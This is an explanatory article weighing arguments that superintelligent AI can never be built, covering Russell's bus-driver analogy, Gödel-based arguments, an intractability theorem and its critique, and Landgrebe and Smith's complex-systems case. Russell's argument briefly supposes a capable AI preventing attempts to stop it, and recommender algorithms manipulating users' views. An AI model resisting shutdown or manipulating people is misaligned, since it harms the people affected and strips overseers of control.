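# Arguments that superintelligent AI will never be built

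## What the claim says and where the phrase comes from

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists, and many researchers, philosophers, economists and commentators doubt that one ever will. Some of them also conclude that the dangers others expect from it deserve little attention. The doubters' reasons differ greatly, but most of them expect AI progress to stop, or slow to almost nothing, before machines reach general or superhuman capability. A short name for this expectation is the stall view.

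Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the most widely used textbook on AI, compared people who reason this way to a bus driver with all of humanity on board. The driver admits that he is heading for a cliff as fast as he can, but says, "trust me, we'll run out of gas before we get there". Russell used the comparison in a New York Times article in October 2019 and, in nearly the same words, in his book *Human Compatible*, published that month.

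In the newspaper, Russell argued that engineers give machines fixed objectives and nobody can write human objectives down completely, so a machine more capable than people would pursue a faulty objective and prevent attempts to stop it. If researchers do not find a better design in time, he wrote, humanity must either curtail AI research and lose its benefits or risk losing control. Some sceptics in the field think they can instead carry on as usual because superintelligent machines will never arrive. Russell ends his argument with the bus driver as his answer to them.

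The comparison fits only people who, like the driver, agree that the cliff is there and have their own foot on the accelerator. Someone who thinks a superintelligent machine would be harmless is disputing that there is a cliff, which is a separate argument. An outside critic who expects the AI companies to fail is a passenger. In an interview with the NZ Herald, Russell used the bus without the joke about fuel: it is going fast, nobody plans to stop it, and it is heading off the cliff. The joke turns this general warning into a reply to the view that progress will stall. As for the accelerator, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

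### The sentence that provoked it

Russell thought he saw a growing "denialism" among AI researchers, some of whom had begun to deny that their field could reach its own long-term goals. His main example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), a magazine article based on a chapter of the book, was a sentence published in 2016 by the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that revisits the same questions about AI every five years. Near the top, AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) says that, whatever films might show, a race of superhuman robots was not in sight "or probably even possible".

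The seventeen authors were writing about life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and they moved straight on to self-driving cars and health care. Russell complained that they had offered no argument or evidence. The closest the overview comes to a reason is a remark that no "general purpose" AI yet existed and that each application took years of focused research. That was a fair description of 2016, but it has no bearing on what is possible. Russell asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He suspected a tribal urge to defend the field against what looked like an attack. In the same article he answers sceptics by name, including two of the seventeen, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI.

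Russell took the sentence to declare human-level or superhuman AI impossible, which is somewhat stronger than what it said. The sentence was a dismissal of film robots, and it included the word "probably". Russell's own view was also qualified. In the book he called success in AI uncertain, thought it quite unlikely within the next few years, and said that several breakthroughs had to come first.

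### The terms

Much of the debate concerns large language models, the technology behind current chatbots. Developers make one by training a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then training it further to do tasks. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run such a system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each an addition or multiplication. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems.

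Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define. The plain meaning is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work about as well as people do. Leibo and colleagues treat machine intelligence as a continuum, with AGI at the human level and superintelligence further along. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about the future of AI, requires only that a system match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions like these and argues that the shared word hides a real disagreement about goals. It quotes one critic who calls AGI "a meaningless concept".

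This matters for anyone who says "never", because a system could meet the economic definition and still fail at plenty of human work that nobody pays much for. Two people might then agree about everything the system could do and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

### Four claims that people run together

"It will never be built" can rest on at least four different claims, and they do not all support the word "never".

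The boldest version of the claim is that superintelligence is impossible in principle. The AI100 sentence is one example, qualified by "probably". Fisher and Severini attribute a claim of this kind to two philosophers of mind, John Searle and Colin McGinn, whom they read as holding that intelligence arises only from biological evolution. If that is right, no machine of any design could ever be superintelligent. It would not rule out a superintelligence reached by modifying biological brains, as Fisher and Severini note, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A bigger difficulty is that Searle's best-known argument sets no limit on how well a machine might perform, which is what people worried about danger have in mind. Searle imagines a man in a room who follows written rules and so produces perfect answers in Chinese without understanding a word, and he concludes only that the room doesn't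 understand Chinese.

Two other claims are that "smarter than human" means nothing and that intelligence has a cap. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, makes the first. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank minds on a single scale. On this view, superintelligence will never be built only because the word has no meaning, and a machine could do any number of tasks better than people without counting as superintelligent. The claim about a cap is more substantial, but it rules out superintelligence only if the cap is close to the human level. One of the arguments that Russell thought hardly worth refuting was that intelligence must be limited because no physical quantity can be infinite. Intelligence may well have a limit, but one far above the human level.

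The claim heard most often from working AI researchers is that present methods will not lead to superintelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both make this claim about large language models. Fisher and Severini quote a version from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that these models learn mostly from records of what humans do, and that learning from humans will not produce better than human performance. If all three are right, superintelligence will require another method. It follows that superintelligence will never be built only if nobody ever finds such a method, and Fisher and Severini themselves observe that some of the known limits may be specific to one type of model and matter less in future.

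Lastly, progress may stall because developers could run short of chips, data, electricity or money, or because each new idea could be harder to find than the last. Part of this case comes from economists who study falling research productivity. Another part comes from the forecaster Theodore Modis, who claims that everything that grows under competition follows an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top. His long-standing opponent, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects technology as a whole to keep growing exponentially, and says the two of them disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. Kurzweil has a point, since someone can know that a curve will flatten without knowing where. Modis once fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and expected use to settle at about 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the current American figure at around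 92%. Modis had called his estimate notional, so the error doesn't count heavily against him, but it shows how far off a fitted ceiling can be even for a quantity that cannot exceed 100%.

A shortage, then, gives "never" only if it is permanent and bites early enough. Otherwise it gives a delay, or a slower climb.

### Who says "never" and who says "later"

Many well-known sceptics do not claim that superintelligence will never be built. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, which is sceptical only compared with the shorter forecasts common in the industry. LeCun and Marcus object to a particular approach but think other designs could succeed. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, was making a point about timing when he likened worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

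Surveys show the same split. In 2016 Etzioni asked AI researchers a single question, when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and presented the result as evidence that experts saw no threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had not asked about threats, and that Russell himself had picked "more than 25 years". They added that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, which implies that about a quarter answered "never".

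Dafoe and Russell also pointed to a survey Bostrom had used, which polled the most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%. More than half also saw at least a 15% chance that its effect on humanity would be bad or catastrophic, so some respondents evidently held both views.

More recent forecasts point in the same direction. Because there is no agreed definition of AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks how likely it is that more than half of its panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Most of the experts expect this to happen, and their median date, if it does, is 2050. Someone could accept all these figures and still expect progress to stop at AGI, but few of these experts seem to expect it to stall below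 the human level.

Fisher and Severini also describe a group they call strong sceptics, who think nobody can make meaningful long-term predictions about technology. They place Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, in this group, and find a similar caution in Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. Such scepticism does not seem to support the stall view, although people sometimes cite these authors for it. "Never" is itself a long-term prediction, and a strong sceptic has no more reason to accept it than to accept Kurzweil's forecast of exponential progress.

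### The two steps behind the reassurance

Suppose that progress does stop for good at some level of capability, S. Whether anyone should feel safer depends on a second level, D, at which AI becomes seriously dangerous. To infer safety from a stall, one has to argue both that progress stops at S and that D is above S. The four claims concern only S. People who find the stall view comforting tend to assume that D is superintelligence itself, so that any stall short of it would be safe.

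A forecaster could correctly predict that AI will level off at the standard of a competent professional in office work and programming, and never reach superintelligence (S). But a system that good at programming can also break into other people's computers competently, unless its makers prevent it, and whoever controls it can run thousands of copies at once. A hospital or power company that could hold off a few human intruders would then have to hold off as many copies as an attacker can pay for. If the forecaster had told the hospital not to worry because superintelligence wasn't coming, she would have been wrong, because the level at which AI becomes dangerous (D) was below S.

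Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a related point in *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), posted under the name thezvi. He sorts people by how far they expect AI to go. One group expects it to do most digital work while remaining a tool under human control. He thinks this group already has reason to fear AI's misuse in cyberattacks and biology, and a concentration of power in few hands. He also thinks their expectation is enough to justify most of the policies then under serious discussion, such as safety testing and audits, and that only more drastic measures, such as an international pause, depend on a belief in superintelligence. Mowshowitz himself expects superintelligence, so he is not a neutral judge of what others should conclude, but his reasoning does not depend on that forecast.

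Russell's book also gives an example of harm from much less capable AI. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are designed to maximise clicks, and he argues that they learned to do so by changing their users' minds, with grave results for democracies. How much of the political damage the algorithms caused is open to dispute. But Russell also says that they "aren't particularly intelligent", so even he, who came up with the bus driver analogy, did not think that only superintelligent AI was dangerous.

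The difference shows up in the arithmetic. Say that someone is 90% confident that progress will stop short of superintelligence, and thinks that, if it does, there is an even chance that it stops below D. Her confidence that a stall will keep her safe should then be 45%, half of what the first figure suggests. (The numbers are invented.)

Kelly's point about dimensions implies that a single S and a single D are also a simplification. If ability comes in many kinds, each kind has its own stopping level and danger level, and the reassurance holds only if progress stops below the danger level in every kind. A system that never learned to use a screwdriver or run a company could still be dangerous because of what it knew about viruses.

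## Arguments from logic and computational complexity

A mathematical proof would be the strongest support for the claim that superintelligence cannot exist, and there are two well-known attempts at one. In the older attempt, the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose use a theorem of logic to argue that no computer can match the human mind. In the newer one, a team of cognitive scientists and computer scientists accept that a computer could match the mind in principle, but argue that nobody could produce the program by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. Both attempts are about human-level ability, but if either proof worked, the same reasoning would rule out superintelligence, at least if that means a machine that does everything people do and does it better.

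### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer could check any proof in it and, given unlimited time, list every theorem. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The logician Kurt Gödel proved his incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. B. Rosser strengthened it slightly in 1936. In Rosser's form, every consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statement of arithmetic.

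Gödel showed how to build such a statement for the system, here called F. Proofs in F are strings of symbols, so one can code them as numbers, and a claim about what F can prove then becomes a claim about numbers. Gödel used this coding to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because F contains enough arithmetic to check its own proofs. But that amounts to proving that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

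In 1961, Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that the human mind is not a computer. A computer that produces mathematical statements by following a program is in effect listing the theorems of a formal system. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that the computer will never produce. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, so Lucas concluded that the human mind is not that computer. An engineer could add G to the computer's axioms, but the new system would have its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas could repeat the argument.

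Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a mathematician learns that the formal system F captures every method of proof she would accept. Because she trusts those methods, she concludes that F is consistent and that its Gödel sentence G is true. She has now established G by methods she accepts, so F should be able to prove it, but F cannot. *Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not rely on "a knowably sound calculation procedure" (one that can be known to yield only truths). Penrose went on to propose that the brain exploits some physical process that no computer can reproduce. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that for Penrose thinking may still be computation, but of a kind that no ordinary computer can carry out.

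The philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised the main objection in 1960, against an earlier argument of the same kind. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this conditional too, because the reasoning behind it is ordinary arithmetic. (Gödel's second theorem follows from this. A consistent F cannot prove G, so it cannot prove its own consistency, which would imply G.) The human therefore outdoes the machine only by knowing that F is consistent.

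Mathematicians have good reason to believe that the textbook axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But in this argument F is supposed to be a complete description of how one person reasons about mathematics, including whatever causes her mistakes. Nobody has such a description, and anyone who did would have a very long program to check. Being confident that a system is consistent does not show that it is. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms he believed were consistent, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them.

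Lucas answered that a mind could not be an inconsistent machine. He argued that everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people are selective. His conclusion does not seem to follow. Frege's axioms were inconsistent, but he did not start asserting that two and two make five. When he learned of the contradiction, he tried to fix the axioms, and a programmer can write software that drops an assumption once it leads to a contradiction.

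Penrose's word "knowably" also leaves open that a mathematician's mind might run on a program whose soundness nobody can establish, or on one that is slightly unsound. Penrose considered both possibilities and found them implausible. He may be right, but Gödel's theorem doesn't rule them out. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, and he did not claim to have proved which.

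The second of Gödel's possibilities is close to the reply that Alan Turing published in 1950, eleven years before Lucas's paper, under the heading "The Mathematical Objection". Turing granted that any particular machine has limits of this kind, and had proved some of the relevant theorems himself, but said that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that someone who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, and another might answer correctly. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley later illustrated human limits with a sentence such as "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself, a limit that does not reflect his mathematical ability.

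Even if Penrose's argument were sound, it would not show that superintelligent AI will never be built. Penrose exempts human brains from the limits he places on computers only by proposing that brains use a physical process computers lack, and an engineer might one day build a device that uses the same process. He accepted this, and said he was not ruling out an intelligent device so long as it was not a computer.

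The argument also barely applies to existing AI systems. Large language models make mistakes and contradict themselves, so their output is not the list of theorems of a consistent formal system, and Gödel's theorem does not limit what they might get right. Turing said in 1947 that such theorems apply to machines that never err, and that one should not expect an intelligent machine to be infallible. Being unable to prove one peculiar sentence about its own program would not make a machine worse at writing software, planning a campaign or designing a virus. It need not matter much even in mathematics, where AI systems have already contributed to research.

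### The intractability theorem

Unlike Lucas, who denied that the mind is a computer program, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that it may be one. That would mean at least one program behaves as people do, namely the one people run, but van Rooij and colleagues claim that nobody can find it, or anything close to it, by learning from data.

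They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution of human behaviour. Each example consists of a situation and something a person might do in it, and the data have no errors or bias. She may use any machine learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her program has to fit into a fixed amount of memory, but she can buy more.

The standard of success is also very low. Van Rooij and colleagues write each situation as a string of n binary digits, so n measures how complex the situations are. Let c be the success rate of random guessing. If people might do any of 5 things out of a possible 100, then c is 5%. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A that satisfies

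Pr[A's response is one a person might give] ≥ c + ε(n).

Here ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. She does not have to succeed every time, as long as her probability of success does not shrink faster than that either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

Their theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². It is intractable if every method needs a number of steps that grows faster than any such power, as 2ⁿ does. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 steps, which a laptop finishes at once. A machine that performs a billion billion steps per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need about 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Increasing n to 110 would raise that to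 about 41 million years.

The proof is a reduction, meaning it shows that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another already known to be hard. The hard problem is an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a stream of examples, each a string of n digits labeled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program below a certain size predicts every label correctly, or no program below that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

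Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could give it the examples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, and test the program it returned on fresh examples. One would repeat this enough times and keep the best program. If that program beat chance, a good predictor must exist, and the first case holds. If it did not, the second case almost certainly holds. All these steps are quick, so a fast learning method would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists.

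The contradiction depends on the assumption that some problems in NP lie outside BPP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. BPP is the class that a computer can solve quickly using random choices, with a small chance of error. Hirahara's puzzle is at least as hard as everything in NP, so if the reduction put it within reach of a BPP method, every problem in NP would be in BPP. Guerzhoy describes this assumption, and the more famous one that P (problems that are quick to solve without random choices) differs from NP, as widely believed but unproven. Most computer scientists would accept a result that rests on them, so their being unproven is a weak objection to the theorem.

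Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of a mind, such as language or reasoning. They say that systems that seem human-like are "decoys" that careful testing will expose. They argue mainly against the claim that AGI is inevitable and the habit of treating AI systems as models of human thought.

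### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a flaw in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues use one symbol for two different things. When they introduce the problem, the symbol stands for the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it stands for any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly. The reduction needs the second meaning because it feeds the learning method examples from an artificial puzzle unrelated to people. A method that learned human behaviour very well might fail on the puzzle, in which case the proof would not reach a contradiction.

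The proof does show that no fast method can learn every pattern a computer can quickly generate. Computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s. The result applies to Dr. Ingenia only if human behaviour is among the patterns that are hard to learn, which van Rooij and colleagues do not show.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof must contain an error, because it would also rule out tasks that computers can already do. The mathematics does not depend on the data being about human behaviour, so the same proof would apply if "human-level AI" were replaced with "recognising ImageNet photographs". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks have been able to classify well since 2012. The proof would also apply to deciding whether a picture is darker or lighter than a medium grey, which a few lines of code can do.

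The paper's first author, Iris van Rooij, has offered a partial answer. According to Guerzhoy, she considers it significant that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. He replies that this excludes far too little, because it still allows distributions that no human would produce, such as one in which a cryptographic function scrambles every response. The paper also includes a more general defence, that Dr. Ingenia's problem is easier than a real engineer's and so gives a lower limit on the real difficulty. But requiring her method to work on every distribution makes her problem harder than the real one in that respect, however clean her data are.

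One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the hard patterns too. Guerzhoy doubts that people do execute arbitrary algorithms. He adds that the data may include the intermediate steps of a calculation, or computer code for it, which would make learning much easier. Hiding information could make the task impossible, for instance if a machine had to predict messages that someone had encrypted with a secret key. But another person couldn't predict those messages either, so a machine that failed would not fall short of human ability.

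### Worst cases and typical cases

The gap in the proof reflects a general difference between the hardest cases of a problem and the cases that actually come up. For example, deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target is among the hardest problems in NP. No known method is fast on every list, and trying every selection from a list of 100 numbers would take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

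Suppose, though, that the list is 3, 5, 11, 22, 45, 90 and the target is 117. Each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, which makes the problem easy. The first five numbers add up to only 86, so any solution must include 90, which leaves 27. The next number, 45, is too big. The numbers before 22 add up to only 19, so 22 must be included, which leaves 5. Then 11 is too big, and 5 completes the sum. This method takes six comparisons instead of a search through 64 possible selections, and a list of 100 numbers with the same pattern would need only 100 comparisons. The intractability of the general problem therefore does not imply that a particular list is hard to solve.

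Evolved proteins may be a natural example of tractable cases of a hard problem. Predicting how an arbitrary chain of amino acids will fold is extremely hard, yet the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this to evolution, which kept only sequences that fold reliably and so found "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean".

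Human behaviour also has plenty of structure. For example, written sentences follow grammar, and chess moves follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not proved that this structure makes all human behaviour learnable. A learning method succeeds when its built-in assumptions suit the data, as those of certain neural networks suit photographs. Nobody may ever find assumptions that suit human thought in general, but van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that nobody will.

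### Brains, existing systems and performance

Van Rooij and colleagues say their theorem would hold even if everything the brain computes is tractable, because it concerns the difficulty of finding such a program, not of running one. But brains also had to be produced somehow, and Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process can tractably produce a creature with human-level language, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so their theorem strictly doesn't cover it. That answer protects the theorem but weakens the paper's broader claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable in itself.

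Children are a harder case for the argument, because they learn from examples of human behaviour and do much better than chance within a few years. The natural explanation is that evolution gave them a head start. But engineers can also give a machine a head start by choosing its design, and the theorem gives no reason to think that only evolution could find a good design.

Existing AI systems raise the same difficulty. Large language models predict what people write next far better than random guessing would, which looks very much like the low standard that Dr. Ingenia supposedly could not meet. Van Rooij and colleagues deny that any existing system meets it. They could add that the theorem is about how the required computation grows with the size of a situation, so success on short, simple situations proves little about long, complex ones. This is true, but it also weakens their conclusion,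 because the theorem does not establish the size at which a machine would fail. Human beings only ever deal with situations of limited size, and a machine might fail before reaching that size or only far beyond it.

Unlike Searle's Chinese room argument, the theorem is about behaviour, so it bears on performance, but only on how well a machine imitates people. A chess program that beats every grandmaster with moves no human would consider does badly by this standard. A superintelligent system would presumably also do many things no human would, so a machine could be superintelligent or dangerous without being good at passing for a person.

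A broader version of the complexity argument does not rely on imitation. If many useful problems are exponentially hard, extra computing power helps little. On a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a million times faster than its rival can handle inputs only about 20 digits longer in the same time. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this reasoning depends on doubtful premises and ignores how much a small advantage in intelligence can be worth. Hard problems are also just as hard for people. A company that plans its delivery routes slightly better than its competitors can win the market without finding the perfect route, and a machine could outperform people in the same way.

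To repair the intractability proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour lacks the kind of structure a machine could learn. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend a similar claim on quite different grounds in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that intelligence arises in complex systems whose behaviour no model we can build will capture.

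## The argument that minds are too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They base their case on the physics of complex systems, not on Gödel's theorem or the theory of intractable problems. They mean their conclusion to be reassuring, and they tell the reader to relax after quoting Elon Musk's warning that AI could become "an immortal dictator".

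### The steps of the argument

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no computer will ever have general intelligence, whatever software it runs. A computer executes algorithms, and every algorithm carries out a mathematical model. In their view, the only way to make a computer as intelligent as a person is to imitate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a model that predicts how the brain and nervous system behave. But these form a complex system, and they argue that nobody can build such a model of a complex system. They add that engineers cannot even match a crow's intelligence. Superintelligence would then be impossible too, because a machine able to design ever better machines would need general intelligence first.

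Complex here does not just mean complicated. A mechanical clock can have hundreds of parts, but equations capture what it does, and Landgrebe and Smith call anything like that a logic system. The philosopher Jonathan Simon goes through the seven marks of a complex system given in the book. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists them roughly as follows:

- its parts and boundaries change over time
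- different kinds of parts interact in different ways
- several basic physical forces act at once
- it is non-ergodic, a term explained below
- a supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium
- its dividing line with its surroundings keeps shifting
- small differences at the start can grow into large ones later (chaos)

His examples are the weather and the stock market. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can model such systems in part, but they rule out a model that covers the whole system and predicts it accurately enough for the task at hand.

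### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

Landgrebe and Smith treat ergodicity as the formal core of their case. Their everyday example is a bottle of water at rest. Over a long enough time, a single molecule spends equal time in equal volumes of the bottle, so following that one molecule gives the same averages as a snapshot of all of them. In general, a process is ergodic for a quantity X if

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

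The left side is the average over time in a single history, and the right side is the average across all possible histories. The process is non-ergodic if the two differ or if the left side never settles on a value.

The physicist Ole Peters gives an example of a non-ergodic process. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so average wealth across all possible outcomes grows by 5% a round. But over a long run a player wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She therefore loses about 5% of her wealth per round, since √0.9 is about 0.949.

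Suppose everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds. The average across all players is then $100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about $13,150. A typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, ends with $100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 52 cents. A few very lucky players account for the high average. A player needs at least 56 wins to come out ahead, and about 86% of players get fewer.

Someone who knew only the average would therefore be badly wrong about what happens to most players. Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. A learning method adjusts a model until its average error on the training examples is small. That error reliably predicts later performance only if the cases in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so no sample of past behaviour can be adequate. In their view, later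 use will always bring cases that the training data did not cover, so good results in training do not guarantee good results in use.

The gamble does not support that last step. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the odds never change. Anyone who watched a few dozen rounds could learn both multipliers and then calculate the average and the typical result, as Landgrebe and Smith do themselves. A process can therefore be non-ergodic without having a distribution that changes. Landgrebe and Smith seem to see the difficulty, because they warn that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which they say lack recurrent patterns. But the argument then depends on that claim about patterns, which needs its own evidence. Human behaviour has many recurrent patterns, as noted earlier in the discussion of the intractability theorem.

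The lack of a guarantee also doesn't make success impossible. A doctor who trained in Norway has no mathematical guarantee of treating patients well in Kenya. She will probably make some mistakes that a local doctor would not, and still do well, because most of what she learned applies in both places.

### Answers from mathematics and physics

Landgrebe and Smith respond to two theoretical objections. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. With enough units, a neural network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Roughly, pairs of units can produce narrow bumps, and enough of these side by side can trace any continuous curve. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives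 to what she does, some network could reproduce it.

They answer that the theorem proves a suitable network exists, but not that training on a limited amount of data would find it. They add that the theorem covers a fixed range of inputs, whereas the natural world is open and keeps shifting. The theorem also assumes there is a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that there is one.

The first part is correct, so no one can derive AGI from the theorem alone. The other two are weaker. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday because of something she learned on Wednesday. Her answer is then not a fixed function of the question alone, but it could still be a fixed function of everything she has experienced so far, since a lifetime of experience is long but finite.

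The other objection comes from physics. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can calculate anything that a person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that can be realised by finite means. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary one doesn't strictly meet this standard. The brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it.

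Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is physical, but they reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They also argue that a simulation would need the brain's equations and its exact starting state, and that nobody could collect the required data on roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy. Even a perfect simulation of one brain, they say, would reproduce only one history and would not predict an open environment.

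The second reply is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a brain particle by particle. The third sets too high a standard, because no human brain contains a model that predicts an open environment either, yet people count as intelligent. A simulated brain that received the same kind of information from its surroundings as a person does, and responded as a person does, would meet the book's own definition of AGI, which requires only that a system handle human problems about as adequately as people do.

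By the end of the paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that simulation may be possible in principle but that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice. This is a considerable retreat from "mathematically impossible".

### Practical and logical impossibility

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, had made much the same criticism of the book three years earlier. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he points out that "cannot" could mean either that mathematicians currently know no method for modelling complex systems or that no such method could exist. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith need to show the second, but their evidence supports only the first.

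In their book, Landgrebe and Smith say they mean "impossible" in the sense that solving the halting problem is impossible. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He did this by showing that such an algorithm would lead to a contradiction. As Rapaport points out, Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They often write that no "known" or "existing" kind of mathematics can model complex systems, which leaves open the possibility that a new kind could.

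Landgrebe and Smith anticipated this objection. They answer that modelling a mind would take a greater mathematical advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible, and that nobody has a proposal for one. In the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), Smith adds, "We are not holding our breath." Their answer is a forecast about mathematics. It may be reasonable, but Feynman's and Heisenberg's opinions about what later generations will discover don't prove it. The book also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine would break a well-tested law of physics, and Landgrebe and Smith name no law that AGI would break.

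### Matching a performance without copying the brain

An inability to model the brain would make AGI impossible only if there were no other way to build it. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system does something, from simulation, which produces the same results by any method. He argues that most AI researchers want the results. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who argue that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

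This difficulty is easy to miss in the first step of their argument. Every program is a mathematical object, so in one sense a computer does run models, but it doesn't follow that the program has to be a model of a brain. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go without modelling how a Go master's neurons work. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can outperform people at games, but say this is because games have fixed rules. So the disagreement is about whether a machine can do well in open-ended settings without copying a person, and the difficulty of modelling brains does not settle that.

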